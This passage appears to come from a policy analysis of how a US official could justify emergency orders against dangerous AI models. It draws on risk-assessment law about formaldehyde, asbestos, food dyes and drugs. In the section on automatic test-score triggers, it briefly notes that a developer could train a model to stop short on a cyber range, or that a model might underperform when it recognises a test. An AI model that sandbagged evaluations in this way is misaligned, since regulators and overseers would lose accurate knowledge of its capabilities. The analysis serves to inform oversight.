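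One measure of the contribution is the share of successful attacks by people with access that would have failed without the model. That share is (p1 − p0) / p1, or 75% in the middle case. Whenever p1 is more than double p0, the share is above half, so any one of those attacks would more likely than not have failed without the model. Some American courts use a similar doubling test when people claim that a drug or chemical made them ill. "Contribute" is a looser word than "cause", though, so the government could argue that a smaller share is enough.

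The result depends on what "without the model" means. The attacker might have had no AI, or today's public information and ordinary software, or the other AI models on the market. The table again uses invented figures, with N at 20, a at 0.25 and the model's p1 at 0.4%.

| Comparison | Chance of success without the model | Added risk per year | Share of successes that needed the model |
|---|---|---|---|
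| No AI | 0.10% | 1.5 points | 75% |
| Public information and ordinary software | 0.15% | 1.25 points | 63% |
| Other available models | 0.30% | 0.5 points | 25% |

The published cyber risk models compare the risk with AI to the risk without any AI. This shows how much AI as a whole has changed the risk, but it overstates the newest AI model's contribution by including dangers that earlier AI models had already created.

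Comparing a model with other available models avoids this, and it best predicts what an order would achieve, since attackers who lose one model will switch to the next best. But a series of small increases in risk can escape control. If three successive models raise the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%, then 0.3%, then 0.4%, each adds half a point to the risk, although together they add 1.5 points. If ten companies release equally capable models at the same time, none of them adds any risk by this measure.

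Tort law, which covers compensation for injuries, has a standard example of the same problem, in which two carelessly set fires merge and burn down a house that either fire alone would have destroyed. Courts have generally refused to let either person who set a fire escape liability by pointing to the other fire. A government lawyer could argue by analogy that one dangerous model doesn't excuse another.

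Comparing a model with public information best fits the FRONTIER Act's exclusion of information available without an AI model, and testers can do this in an uplift trial. Comparing it with other models still helps in choosing a remedy. If suspending one model would reduce the risk by only half a percentage point because attackers would switch to another, the Secretary of Commerce might do better to require the same safeguard of every company whose model presents the danger.

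### The objection about false precision

A figure such as 1.5% looks like a measurement even when three of its four inputs are guesses. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe worried that adding detail to a risk model without good data would create "a false sense of accuracy". Small changes in the assumptions can reverse a conclusion. Nobody can check the forecasts against outcomes either, because the catastrophes they predict haven't happened.

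Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, considered limits on the formula's result, such as a maximum number of percentage points that a model may add to the chance of a large cyberattack. They found such limits more principled than capability thresholds but judged risk estimates too unreliable to decide cases by themselves. They also warned that companies would have a reason to produce artificially low estimates. They recommended using risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on those thresholds.

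The usual reply is that a verbal judgment hides the same assumptions. An official who writes only that a risk is "material" has still assumed that enough people will try, get access and succeed, but no one else can tell what the official assumed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) adds that a prediction of "significantly" more damage is hard to prove wrong. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and the yearly totals don't move, people know to look for the error. Numerical estimates also allow a check that would be impossible if a memo only called each step "plausible". In a small experiment, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to an expert reviewer, and the reviewer objected to all three.

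The reply gives a persuasive reason to write the assumptions down, but they are still guesses. How much precision an official needs depends on the decision. According to Jackson and colleagues, two risk models can produce very different estimates of yearly damage but the same answer about which safeguard would reduce it most. That may be enough to choose the terms of an order. They also point out that risk models tend to give a lower bound, since these models cover only some of the ways an AI model could cause harm. A lower bound is a poor basis for declaring an AI model safe, but it can support a finding of danger if it is already above the legal threshold and its inputs are sound.

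An official can also work backward from the threshold. Suppose an added risk must reach 1% a year to count as material, which is another invented figure. With a at 0.25 and an uplift of 0.3 percentage points, reaching that threshold takes at least 14 serious attempts a year. Intelligence analysts may be unable to say whether there are 20 or 50, but they may have good evidence that there are more than 14. If their range is 5 to 30, the finding depends on a guess about N, and a better capability test won't narrow that range.

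## Environmental precedents for findings built on extrapolation

Toxicologists usually have to estimate harms they can't observe. An agency that wants to know whether traces of a chemical in tap water cause cancer can't experiment on people, and it doesn't want to wait until enough of them fall ill. It has to estimate the risk to people from tests on rats at far higher doses. An official who has only an AI model's score on practice networks must similarly estimate the harm it could do on real ones. Courts have been reviewing environmental agencies' extrapolations since the 1970s, upholding some and rejecting others.

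### The four steps of the Red Book

The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known as the Red Book, set out the standard method for assessing risk. A later National Academies chapter, *Revision of 1983 Framework To Incorporate Ecological Risk Assessment*, restates the method's four steps. The table applies each step to formaldehyde gas from home insulation and suggests an AI counterpart.

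| Step | Question | Formaldehyde | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Can it cause the harm at all? | Rats that breathed it got nasal cancer | Without safeguards, the model completes a simulated attack |
| Dose-response assessment | How does the harm change with the dose? | Tumor rates at several concentrations | How much more often attackers succeed as models improve |
| Exposure assessment | Who gets how much? | Concentrations in insulated homes | How many attackers get past the safeguards |
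| Risk characterization | How large is the risk, and how uncertain? | Up to 51 extra cancers per million residents | An added yearly chance of catastrophe, with a range |

Hazard identification applies fairly well to AI. Toxicologists give rats very high doses because they have few animals and little time, and AI testers remove safeguards and give the model good tools for much the same reason. Both groups learn whether the harm is possible under extreme conditions, but not how often it would happen under ordinary ones.

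Dose-response assessment does not transfer well to AI models because a model has no obvious dose. Hours of use would be a poor measure, since novices who used models more in Active Site's laboratory trial did no better at cell culture. A benchmark score is a better candidate. Murray and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts for estimates at five levels of difficulty, and the results resemble a dose-response curve. However, they are expert opinions rather than observed outcomes like the tumor counts toxicologists use.

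A different problem for exposure assessment is that attackers adapt. Halving the formaldehyde in a house roughly halves the amount its residents breathe, but blocking half of the known ways past a developer's safeguards may not reduce attackers' access at all, because they can switch to the other half.

AI assessments also go out of date much faster. The gas from foam insulation declined over several years in a pattern that officials could measure, but a model's danger can rise within hours if somebody publishes a way around its safeguards, and fall again when the developer blocks that method. An official should therefore date each assessment and list the changes that would invalidate it, such as a new tool, a new safeguard or a leak of the model's weights.

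### Default assumptions

A default assumption is a rule of inference that an agency adopts in advance for use where the science is incomplete. The best-known example is the linear no-threshold assumption for carcinogens, under which risk falls in proportion to dose and reaches zero only at zero dose.

Suppose a chemical gives tumors to an extra 10% of rats at a certain dose, and people take in one ten-thousandth of that dose. On the linear assumption, their extra risk is one ten-thousandth of 10%, or 10 in a million. If there is a threshold below which the body repairs the damage, their risk may be zero. No affordable experiment could show which is right, because detecting so small an effect would take hundreds of thousands of rats. Yet if all 340 million Americans were exposed, the linear assumption would predict 3,400 extra cancers, when a threshold might mean there would be none.

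The assumption makes most sense for chemicals that damage DNA, because a single mutation might be enough to start a cancer. Even then, risk need not rise in a straight line with dose at high doses. In the main formaldehyde study, 43% of the rats that breathed an average of 14.3 parts per million developed nasal cancer. A straight line from that result down to zero would predict about 17% at 5.6 parts per million and 6% at 2, but neither group had a statistically significant increase in cancers.

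The National Academies defended default assumptions as a protection against favoritism, because without them an agency might choose whichever model gave the politically convenient answer for a particular substance. The agency could depart from a default when it had better evidence, but according to a discussion in the National Academies' *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993), it seldom did. EPA's cancer guidelines (2005) reversed the order of work, so that its scientists analyze the available evidence first and use a default only if a gap remains.

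The methods that the Secretary of Commerce could publish under the FRONTIER Act might include default assumptions for AI. One could be that a model that completes an undefended cyber range can also break into the networks of small businesses. The Secretary could then act without a new field study for every model, and developers would know in advance what the Secretary would infer. The default would need some scientific support, since even the Benzene plurality, which allowed cautious assumptions, required that reputable scientists support them.

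### When a default must give way

Chlorine kills microbes in drinking water but leaves traces of chloroform, which causes tumors in rodents. The Safe Drinking Water Act requires EPA to set a goal for each contaminant at a level with no known or expected health effects, plus a margin of safety. In 1994 EPA proposed a goal of zero for chloroform because it had no evidence of a safe threshold.

A panel of experts then concluded that chloroform probably causes tumors by killing cells, which the body rapidly replaces with new ones. A dose too small to kill cells should therefore not cause cancer. EPA agreed in March 1998. It calculated a goal of 600 parts per billion for cancer alone, then lowered it to 300 because chloroform also damages the liver. That December it set the goal at zero anyway, explaining that it wanted to consult its Science Advisory Board and couldn't do so before a statutory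 deadline.

The D.C. Circuit struck down the zero goal in *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000). The statute required the "best available" science, and EPA could not set aside its own conclusion merely because later evidence might contradict it, a possibility "that will always be present". EPA also argued that it might have overestimated the share of people's chloroform exposure that comes from water, in which case the goal should be 70. The court replied that this uncertainty might justify a goal of 70, the bottom of the range, but not one outside the range. EPA later set the goal at 70.

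An official assessing an AI model could use the same reasoning. If the evidence supports a relative uplift between 1.4 and 4.5, the official may have grounds to plan for 4.5 but not for 10. The court relied partly on the drinking water law's requirement to use the best available science, but it also called the rule arbitrary and capricious. The FRONTIER Act applies the arbitrary and capricious test to final orders, so a developer could cite the case even if the bill has no similar science requirement.

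The chloroform panel had explained why small doses should be harmless, which is stronger evidence against a default than failing to find an effect. The Active Site trial found no overall benefit from models in the laboratory, but its interval was too wide to rule out a doubling of success. To displace a default about AI, a developer would do better to identify a step that novices can't complete even with the model's help, and to show why they can't.

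### The formaldehyde ban

In the 1970s, contractors insulated American homes by pumping foam into the walls, where it hardened. The foam gave off formaldehyde, and some residents complained of sore eyes, coughing and headaches. The Consumer Product Safety Commission investigated 350 homes. It was still looking into the complaints when the industry told it that formaldehyde had given rats cancer. In April 1982, after six years of work, the Commission banned the foam in homes and schools.

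The Commission fed the rat results into a computer model along with formaldehyde measurements from 1,164 insulated homes. For someone who spent 16 hours a day in such a home for nine years, the estimated extra risk of cancer was between zero and 51 in a million.

The Fifth Circuit's *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983) struck down the ban on urea-formaldehyde foam insulation. The Commission wanted to estimate the risk in an average insulated home, but 827 of the 1,164 homes in its data belonged to people who had complained. It also tested nine wall panels in laboratories, and two unusual panels raised the average formaldehyde level from 0.07 to 0.13 parts per million. The court also thought a single rat experiment with "only 240 subjects" couldn't support an exact estimate of cancer risk, because "[t]o make precise estimates, precise data are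 required."

The court was right about the homes. A Canadian study in the record had measured average formaldehyde levels of 0.054 parts per million in insulated homes whose owners had made inquiries, 0.040 in insulated homes chosen at random, and 0.034 in homes without the foam. The foam therefore appeared to add 0.020 in the first group but only 0.006 in the random sample, less than a third as much. The Commission objected that the study had ignored the age of the foam, but that doesn't explain why the Commission took no random sample of its own.

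The court's criticism of the rat study is much weaker, because the study was one of the firmer parts of the estimate. A standard cancer test uses about 50 animals of each sex at each dose, so 240 is a large group. The court worried that 20 more or 20 fewer rats with tumors would have changed the result drastically. That would have moved the tumor rate from 43% to about 51% or 35%, a small change compared with the nearly 180-fold extrapolation from 14.3 parts per million in the experiment to 0.08 in the average insulated home. The court noted doubts about the weakest parts of the estimate, the linear assumption and the assumption that rats and people are equally sensitive, but declined to resolve them.

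The ruling is also open to legal criticism, because the court called the Commission's figure a precise prediction although the model gave a range whose lower end was zero. The substantial-evidence test doesn't let judges reweigh the evidence, and a panel of 16 government scientists had judged the rat study valid. The Commission asked for a rehearing, citing "several significant factual and legal errors", but the ban never returned. In 2004 the International Agency for Research on Cancer concluded that formaldehyde causes cancer in people, which supports the Commission on the hazard but not on the figure of 51 in a million.

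The Commission's other finding, on irritation, failed for nearly the opposite reason. The Commission had many complaints but no estimate of how often the foam made people ill. A National Academy of Sciences committee had said that somewhat less than 20% of people might react to concentrations of 0.25 parts per million, well above the level in most insulated homes. The Fifth Circuit considered this estimate "worth exactly nothing". It wanted to know "at least in general terms" how likely the injury was at the concentrations people actually breathed.

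The Commission lost on cancer because its estimate was more precise than its data supported, and on irritation because it had no usable estimate. An official writing about an AI model could avoid both mistakes by giving a rough range for realistic conditions and saying which inputs make it wide. The choice of test targets matters as much as the choice of homes did. If testers pick practice networks because earlier models broke into them, they will learn little from the success rate about an average company's network.

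### The asbestos ban

EPA had much better evidence against asbestos, which causes lung cancer and other fatal diseases in people who work with it. A panel reviewed more than a hundred studies. In 1989, after ten years of work, EPA banned almost all asbestos products in three stages. It expected the ban to save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted future deaths, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million.

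In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit vacated EPA's asbestos rule, although the agency could still ban products that had already left the market. The court accepted most of EPA's science and objected mainly to the remedy. It rejected the industry's complaints that EPA had treated different asbestos types and fiber lengths alike, leaving such judgments to the agency.

At the time, the Toxic Substances Control Act required EPA to use the "least burdensome" measure that would protect people adequately. EPA had compared a ban with taking no further action, but had not calculated how many lives warning labels or stricter workplace controls would save. By EPA's own figures, banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives at a cost of $128 million to $227 million, or roughly $43 million to $76 million per life.

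EPA had also declined to assess what people would use instead of asbestos. One substitute, plastic pipe, contains vinyl chloride, a carcinogen, and engineers EPA had hired doubted that asbestos-free replacement brakes would work safely in cars designed for asbestos brakes. After the hearings had closed, EPA estimated some workers' exposure from data on similar jobs. Those estimates accounted for almost 80% of the expected benefit for gaskets, and the industry never had a chance to challenge them.

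Some of this criticism was fair, especially about the late estimates. But the court went beyond the statute's words by telling EPA to calculate the costs and benefits of each alternative, beginning with the mildest. For an agency regulating dozens of products, that could mean hundreds of analyses. The court also treated EPA's cost per life saved as proof that the agency hadn't taken costs seriously, even though it said it was not deciding how much a life is worth.

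The court's use of the numbers is open to criticism too. EPA had counted only the lives saved over 13 years, although asbestos diseases often take decades to appear. The court rightly called that period too short, yet it relied on the inflated cost per life that the short period produced. It also compared the few lives saved by banning asbestos pipe with an estimate of up to 20 deaths a year from all plastics plants of the relevant kind. It should have counted only the deaths attributable to the extra plastic pipe that would replace asbestos pipe.

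In a trade report published a week after the decision, environmentalists said the ruling proved the law inadequate (cited in Nakayama, 1992). According to Rothschild (2024), people long considered the law a dead letter afterward. Congress amended it in 2016 and removed the "least burdensome" requirement. EPA must now decide, without considering costs, whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk. It weighs costs and alternatives only when it chooses a remedy.

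In 2024 EPA used the amended law to ban chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported. The Environmental Defense Fund (2022) had supported the proposal but wanted some of the bans to take effect within 180 days instead of two years. Industry groups, a steelworkers' union and health campaigners challenged the final rule in the Fifth Circuit. They were still filing briefs in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2025) in September 2025, including one from the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization.

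The July FRONTIER bill resembles the amended law, because the Secretary's finding doesn't include a comparison of costs and benefits. But the Secretary would still face the questions about alternatives and substitutes when choosing the terms of an order. If the Secretary suspended a well-guarded commercial model and its users moved to a downloadable one with no safeguards, the order could increase the danger, much as a ban on asbestos brakes might have caused more road deaths. A developer with evidence of this should put it in the record, and the Secretary should respond to it.

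### A rule that needs no forecast

Congress has sometimes avoided prediction. The Delaney Clause prohibits the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving a color additive "found … to induce cancer in man or animal". In the Red Book's terms, the assessment stops after hazard identification, so no one has to estimate a dose-response curve or count the people exposed.

In 1986 the FDA tried to soften the rule by approving two dyes for cosmetics, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, although both had caused cancer in laboratory animals. Government scientists had estimated the lifetime risk to users at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. The FDA argued that the law doesn't cover trivial risks and that any risk below one in a million was trivial.

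In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit agreed that the risks were trivial. Eating one peanut with the permitted amount of a certain mold toxin every 250 days would be nine times as risky as the red dye. The court still ruled against the FDA, "with some reluctance", because Congress had written an automatic rule. The FDA had discretion in deciding whether a test showed cancer, but none after that. The court also rejected the agency's argument that a dye with a trivial risk to people doesn't "induce cancer" in the legal sense, because accepting it would have let the agency use the same risk forecast to avoid the rule.

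Judge Stephen Williams, who later wrote the chloroform opinion, gave several reasons why Congress might have wanted such a rigid rule. In 1960 the government's health secretary had testified that no one could identify a safe dose of a carcinogen. Dyes also seemed easy to give up, and Delaney himself said they had no value "except so-called eye appeal". And Congress could change the law if the science changed. Williams also saw that the rule could increase risk, because a company that can't use a dye with a one-in-20-million cancer risk might switch to one with a one-in-10-million risk of some other poisoning.

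The clause still works this way. In January 2025 the FDA (2025) revoked its approval of Red No. 3, a cherry-red dye used in candy and cakes, because of two studies in which male rats developed cancer. The agency said the dye causes cancer in those rats through a hormonal process that doesn't occur in humans. It revoked the approval "as a matter of law", but told the public that the evidence didn't support claims of a risk to people.

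### A test score as an automatic trigger

Suppose Congress banned the release of any model that completes The Last Ones, UK AISI's 32-step cyber range, in at least 6 of 10 attempts. An official could enforce the ban the day the results came in, without estimating how many attackers exist or how many would get past the safeguards. Developers would know the rule in advance, and an administration would find it harder to favor one company over another. In court, the parties would mostly dispute whether the testers had run the test properly.

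Chance alone would cause many errors. A model with a true success rate of 40% would have about a 17% chance of reaching 6 out of 10 and triggering the ban, and one with a true rate of 70% would have about a 15% chance of falling short. Requiring 60 successes in 100 attempts would cut both error rates to about 1% or less, but it wouldn't make the range any more like a real network with people defending it. The ban could still remove a model that poses little danger, as the Delaney Clause did with Red No. 3, and miss one that is dangerous for reasons other than hacking.

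A model's capabilities can also be hidden during testing, unlike a dye's effect on a rat. A developer could train its model to stop at step 31, or a model might underperform if it recognized the test. And a general-purpose model is worth far more than a food coloring, partly because defenders use it to find the same flaws that attackers look for.

The trigger would also become outdated. The Delaney Clause has stayed in force for more than 60 years, while toxicology has changed a great deal. Within a year or two, almost every new model might complete a range that only the best ones complete now, and the law would then ban them all. Congress could let an agency replace the test when it became too easy, but the agency would have to judge which new test indicated a comparable danger. That judgment requires some of the forecasting that the trigger was supposed to avoid.

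These problems matter less if the consequence is mild. A score of 6 out of 10 could trigger a two-week delay while testers ran another 100 attempts and tested the model on a network with active defenders. If the score turned out to be a false alarm, the developer would lose two weeks. If the same score triggered a permanent ban, the developer would have to ask Congress to change the law.

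## Drug regulation: surrogate endpoints, burden of proof and emergency withdrawal

Congress can also deal with an uncertain forecast by deciding in advance which side bears the burden of proof. If the evidence is thin, a manufacturer cannot start selling a new drug in the United States, and the government cannot take an approved drug off the market in an emergency.

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires officials to refuse a drug if the company's tests "do not show" that it is safe, or if they have too little information to tell. The company must also provide "substantial evidence" that the drug works. The statute defines this as adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts, which is much more demanding than the reasonable-mind test that courts apply under the same name. Officials must therefore refuse a drug that has had no proper trials, even if nobody has reason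 to suspect a problem with it.

### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof does more than break ties, because the two sides often have to prove different things. Suppose the evidence puts the risk that a model adds between 0.01% and 2% a year, and nobody can narrow the range. A licensing law might require the developer to show that the risk is below 0.1%, while an emergency stop-order law might require the government to show that it is above 1%. Neither side can meet its burden, so the model stays off the market under a licensing law like the MONITOR Act and on the market under a stop-order law like the FRONTIER Act.

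When a manufacturer has to prove safety, a regulator can act on a weak study, as the FDA did with the food dye Red No. 2. The FDA had approved the dye provisionally and postponed the final deadline 15 times between 1963 and 1976. By then Soviet researchers had reported that the dye caused cancer in rodents, and the FDA's own study was too flawed to prove it safe. The agency ended the approval and the courts upheld the decision, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Certified Color Mfrs. Ass'n v. Mathews*. The FDA's study would have been poor evidence that the dye was dangerous, but the manufacturers had to prove that it was safe. The postponements also show a risk for AI licensing, because a regulator who can keep extending a provisional approval may never make a final decision.

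Once the FDA has approved a drug, the burden of proof is divided between the agency and the manufacturer. To withdraw approval through ordinary proceedings, the agency needs new evidence which, together with the old, shows that the drug "is not shown to be safe". It doesn't have to prove that the drug is dangerous. Two rulings on DES, a synthetic hormone that farmers gave to livestock, show how much new evidence the agency needs. In 1973 the FDA withdrew approval of DES pellets, but Leventhal (1974) set the order aside because the agency had to connect its new evidence to safety before the manufacturers had to prove anything. The FDA tried again in 1979. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Rhone-Poulenc, Inc., Hess & Clark Division v. Food and Drug Administration* (1981), the agency had now shown that DES remained in edible parts of the animals and that nobody could determine a safe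 level for people. The D.C. Circuit held that this was enough to shift the burden to the manufacturers.

An AI licensing law could divide the burden in the same way. If new software tools let an approved model complete a cyber range that it had failed before release, the regulator would present that result, and the developer would then have to show that the model was still safe. For a model already in use, this seems fairer than letting the regulator reopen an approval on a hunch or making it prove every step from the test to a catastrophe. This approach works only if the developer had to show safety to get approval, so it would fit the MONITOR Act better than the FRONTIER Act.

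The main drawback of requiring approval is delay. The drug law gives officials 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing, unless both sides agree on more time. UK AISI found that the best closed models led the best downloadable one in hacking ability by about that long, so by the end of such a review the public might already have a downloadable model as capable as the one still awaiting approval.

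Drug companies can begin trials on people sooner, 30 days after giving the agency the required information, unless it imposes a "clinical hold", for example because the drug poses an unreasonable risk to the participants. An AI developer could similarly give 30 days' notice and then open a model to a few hundred vetted users. The regulator could stop this by giving written reasons, and the results of this limited release would inform the decision on full release.

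### Benchmarks as surrogate endpoints

The FDA can grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious condition that lacks good treatments, because some patients would die before a long trial ended. According to Witten (2023), *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations*, the company must show that the drug affects a surrogate endpoint or an "intermediate clinical endpoint", such as a longer pregnancy. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome that matters because they expect it to predict that outcome. Tumor size, for example, may stand in for survival. The effect on either type of endpoint must be "reasonably likely" to predict a clinical benefit, and where that link is uncertain, the company must run a further trial to verify it.

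A benchmark score is a surrogate endpoint when an official uses it to predict harm. Construct validity isn't enough to make it a good surrogate. A test may measure hacking ability very well and still predict harm poorly if hacking ability has little effect on how much damage attackers do.

A correlation with the outcome is not enough to validate a surrogate. Smokers with yellow fingers get more lung cancer than people with clean ones, but cleaning their fingers would not lower their risk. Statisticians compare many trials of different treatments to test whether *changing* the surrogate changes the outcome. Blood pressure is a good surrogate for stroke because, across many trials, the drugs that lowered it more also tended to prevent more strokes.

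### Heart-rhythm drugs that suppressed the wrong thing

A heart attack can leave a person with extra heartbeats, which sometimes turn into a fatal disturbance of the heart's rhythm. Drugs that suppress the extra beats therefore seemed an obvious way to save lives, as *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this directly. Researchers first gave the drugs to heart attack survivors who had frequent extra beats, and kept the people in whom a drug suppressed these beats, about three quarters. They then randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo. Everyone in the main trial had therefore already improved on the surrogate endpoint.

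According to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991), 63 of the 755 people taking encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about 48 extra deaths per thousand people treated. Two thirds of the deaths came from disturbances of the heart's rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. The researchers had stopped this part of the trial early because of the deaths.

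Improving a surrogate can therefore make the outcome worse. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse every question that resembles those in a bioweapons evaluation. The model's score falls, so it looks safer. But determined attackers can still get help by rephrasing their questions, while a hospital researcher trying to detect one of the pathogens in the evaluation is refused and gives up.

People can draw the wrong conclusions from a sound trial by applying its results too widely. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 paper, argues that doctors extended the CAST results to patients with heart conditions that the trial hadn't covered. Similarly, an established link between AI test scores and amateur break-ins at small companies would be weak evidence of what a state's hackers could do to a power grid.

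### Makena

Makena was a weekly injection for women who were pregnant with one baby and had previously given birth too early. Its approval relied on a trial of 463 women. *Safety review of hydroxyprogesterone caproate in women* reports that 36.3% of women on the drug delivered before 37 weeks, compared with 54.9% on placebo, and that the researchers stopped the trial early because the benefit seemed clear. The trial was not designed to show a reduction in an overall index of newborn deaths and illness, and it did not show one. In February 2011 the FDA accepted the longer pregnancies as an intermediate endpoint reasonably likely to predict healthier babies, and required a second trial.

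That trial enrolled 1,708 women, nearly four times as many. The drug had no significant effect on either of the trial's two main measures, deliveries before 35 weeks and the index of newborn deaths and illness. *Prevention of Preterm Birth with Progesterone* gives preterm birth rates of 11% with the drug and 11.5% with placebo, and newborn illness rates of 5.6% and 5.0%, respectively.

Makena failed differently from the heart drugs, which reliably suppressed extra heartbeats but didn't save lives. Makena's effect on the endpoint itself disappeared in the larger trial, so there was little reason to ask whether longer pregnancies meant healthier babies. A model that scores well on one cyber range could likewise score poorly on another, before anyone has asked what the first score implied about real attacks. Stopping the smaller trial early may have contributed, since trials that stop when the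 results look best tend to exaggerate them. Testers who stop as soon as a model looks alarming will exaggerate its success rate for the same reason.

Covis, the manufacturer, argued that the second trial had enrolled women at lower risk, mostly outside the United States. The FDA's drug center replied that Makena hadn't worked in any of the subgroups the researchers had planned to examine. Outside advisers voted 15–0 that the second trial hadn't verified a benefit to newborns, and 13–1, with one abstention, that the evidence as a whole didn't show that Makena prevented preterm birth. The FDA withdrew its approval of Makena and eight generic applications on April 6, 2023 (FDA, 2023).

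The FDA could withdraw Makena because the drug was "no longer shown to be effective", without having to prove that it was useless. The withdrawal still took two and a half years from the drug center's proposal, and Makena remained approved throughout. Congress has since changed some of the withdrawal procedures for later cases. An AI law that puts the burden of proof on the developer but leaves the model on sale during a long dispute may protect the public much less than it appears to.

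A legislature could reverse accelerated approval by letting an official briefly restrict a model when a test score is "reasonably likely" to predict serious harm, provided the government runs a more rigorous test by a fixed date. The restriction should lapse automatically if the government misses the date or the second test doesn't confirm the danger. Otherwise a provisional restriction could last as long as Makena's provisional approval, which was 12 years. The FRONTIER Act doesn't contain this lower standard, so it would need new wording.

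### Validating an AI test against real harm

To validate a hacking test, researchers would need pre-release scores for many different models and a count of the real attacks in which each model played a part. They would have to adjust for the number of users, the strength of the safeguards and any general rise in crime. The most useful evidence would come from accidents, such as a safeguard failing for a random tenth of users for a month, because these come closest to a randomized trial, which would be unethical to run.

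This is possible for common crimes. Suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks of some kind each year and a new model doubles the rate. Researchers who want an 80% chance of detecting the doubling, and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, have to watch for about a month, the time in which nine attacks would be expected without the model. For a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year, the same calculation gives 450 years, and nothing else that affects the risk may change during that time.

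Acting on a score also makes it harder to learn whether the score was right. Once Makena was standard treatment in the United States, few American women joined the second trial, and 61% of its participants came from Russia and Ukraine. If a developer adds strong safeguards because of an alarming score and no attack follows, nobody can tell whether the safeguards worked or the score was a false alarm.

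Researchers can get closer to measuring real harm by using intermediate endpoints. A company could let testers use a model to attack its live network, and a laboratory could let novices use one to try to make a harmless virus. If benchmark scores predicted those results across many models, an official would have a much better reason to rely on them. The official would still have to extrapolate from a break-in to mass casualties, and that extrapolation could be plausible but wrong, as it was for the doctors who prescribed the heart drugs.

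### Phenformin and the arithmetic of imminence

Phenformin was a pill that controlled blood sugar in adults with diabetes who didn't depend on insulin. It could also cause lactic acidosis, a buildup of acid in the blood that is often fatal. In October 1976, an FDA committee unanimously recommended taking it off the market. The following April, the Health Research Group, a consumer organization, petitioned Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, to suspend it as an "imminent hazard". The FDA began ordinary withdrawal proceedings in May and held a public hearing on the petition a week later. Califano issued the suspension on July 25, 1977.

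Corcoran (1977), in *Forsham v. Califano*, sets out the calculation behind the order:

1. Between 0.25 and 4 of every 1,000 users developed lactic acidosis each year. The FDA's Bureau of Drugs based this range on manufacturers' information, foreign research, studies at university medical centers and hospital reports.
2. About half of those patients died, which gives between 0.125 and 2 deaths per 1,000 users a year.
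3. At that rate, between 4 and 60 users would die each month. The opinion doesn't state the number of users, but these figures imply between 360,000 and 385,000.
4. Ordinary proceedings could take another six to twelve months, during which between 10 and 700 people could die.

The final range is slightly odd, since four deaths a month for six months comes to 24, not 10, and the opinion doesn't explain the difference. The discrepancy hardly affected the decision, because even ten deaths during the proceedings would be serious harm. The Bureau also compared phenformin with other widely used drugs that sometimes kill patients, and found that phenformin's death rate was 5 to 80 times higher.

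Califano weighed five criteria. The table shows the evidence for each and what an official might consider for an AI model.

| Criterion | Phenformin | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of the harm during ordinary proceedings | About half of lactic acidosis cases were fatal | The casualties or damage in the threat model |
| Likelihood of that harm during the proceedings | 10 to 700 expected deaths | The chance of a catastrophe, or of an irreversible release, before they end |
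| Risk to users from sudden removal | Patients needed time to change treatment | Harm to hospitals or security teams that depend on the model |
| Likelihood that ordinary proceedings would end in withdrawal | The expert committee had been unanimous | The chance of losing approval, if the law requires one |
| Other ways to protect people | Stronger labels, which Califano thought would work too slowly | A filter, or stricter checks on users |

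The FRONTIER Act has no counterpart to the likelihood of eventual withdrawal, because it provides no ordinary proceeding after the emergency. An emergency suspension of a drug only has to last until such a proceeding, where the manufacturer must again show that the drug is safe. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to justify each renewal itself.

An FDA rule in eCFR's *General Administrative Rulings and Decisions* lets officials declare an imminent hazard "at any point in the chain of events" that may lead to harm, even if no one has yet suffered the final injury. A government lawyer could cite the rule to support acting before a developer releases a model's weights, though it covers only products under the drug law.

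Califano gave doctors 90 days to move most patients to other treatments, and arranged a limited supply of phenformin for the few whose need for it outweighed the risk. At the Bureau's rates, between 12 and 180 people could have died in those 90 days if everyone had kept taking the drug. An emergency order can evidently make allowances for the harm it would cause. An AI order might need similar exceptions, but a 90-day transition would take up the full duration of a final order under the FRONTIER Act.

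### The doctors' challenge

Seven doctors and six patients sued to block the suspension. They argued that "imminent hazard" meant a crisis, and that officials couldn't call the danger imminent after having much of the data for so long. Two days before the 90 days ran out, Judge Howard Corcoran refused to block the order. He adopted the procedural reading from the pesticide cases. In his view, the age of the data didn't matter because officials had worked out the size of the risk only when they re-examined the data after the May hearing. He also held that Califano didn't have to try new labels first or deal with every equally dangerous drug at the same time.

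The case supports Califano's method more than his numbers. Corcoran was deciding only whether to block the order while the lawsuit continued, and he assumed the Bureau's projection was valid. He noted that if the doctors later proved the projection baseless, the suspension would arguably be arbitrary. He also denied the government's request for judgment without a trial, because the parties still disagreed about important facts.

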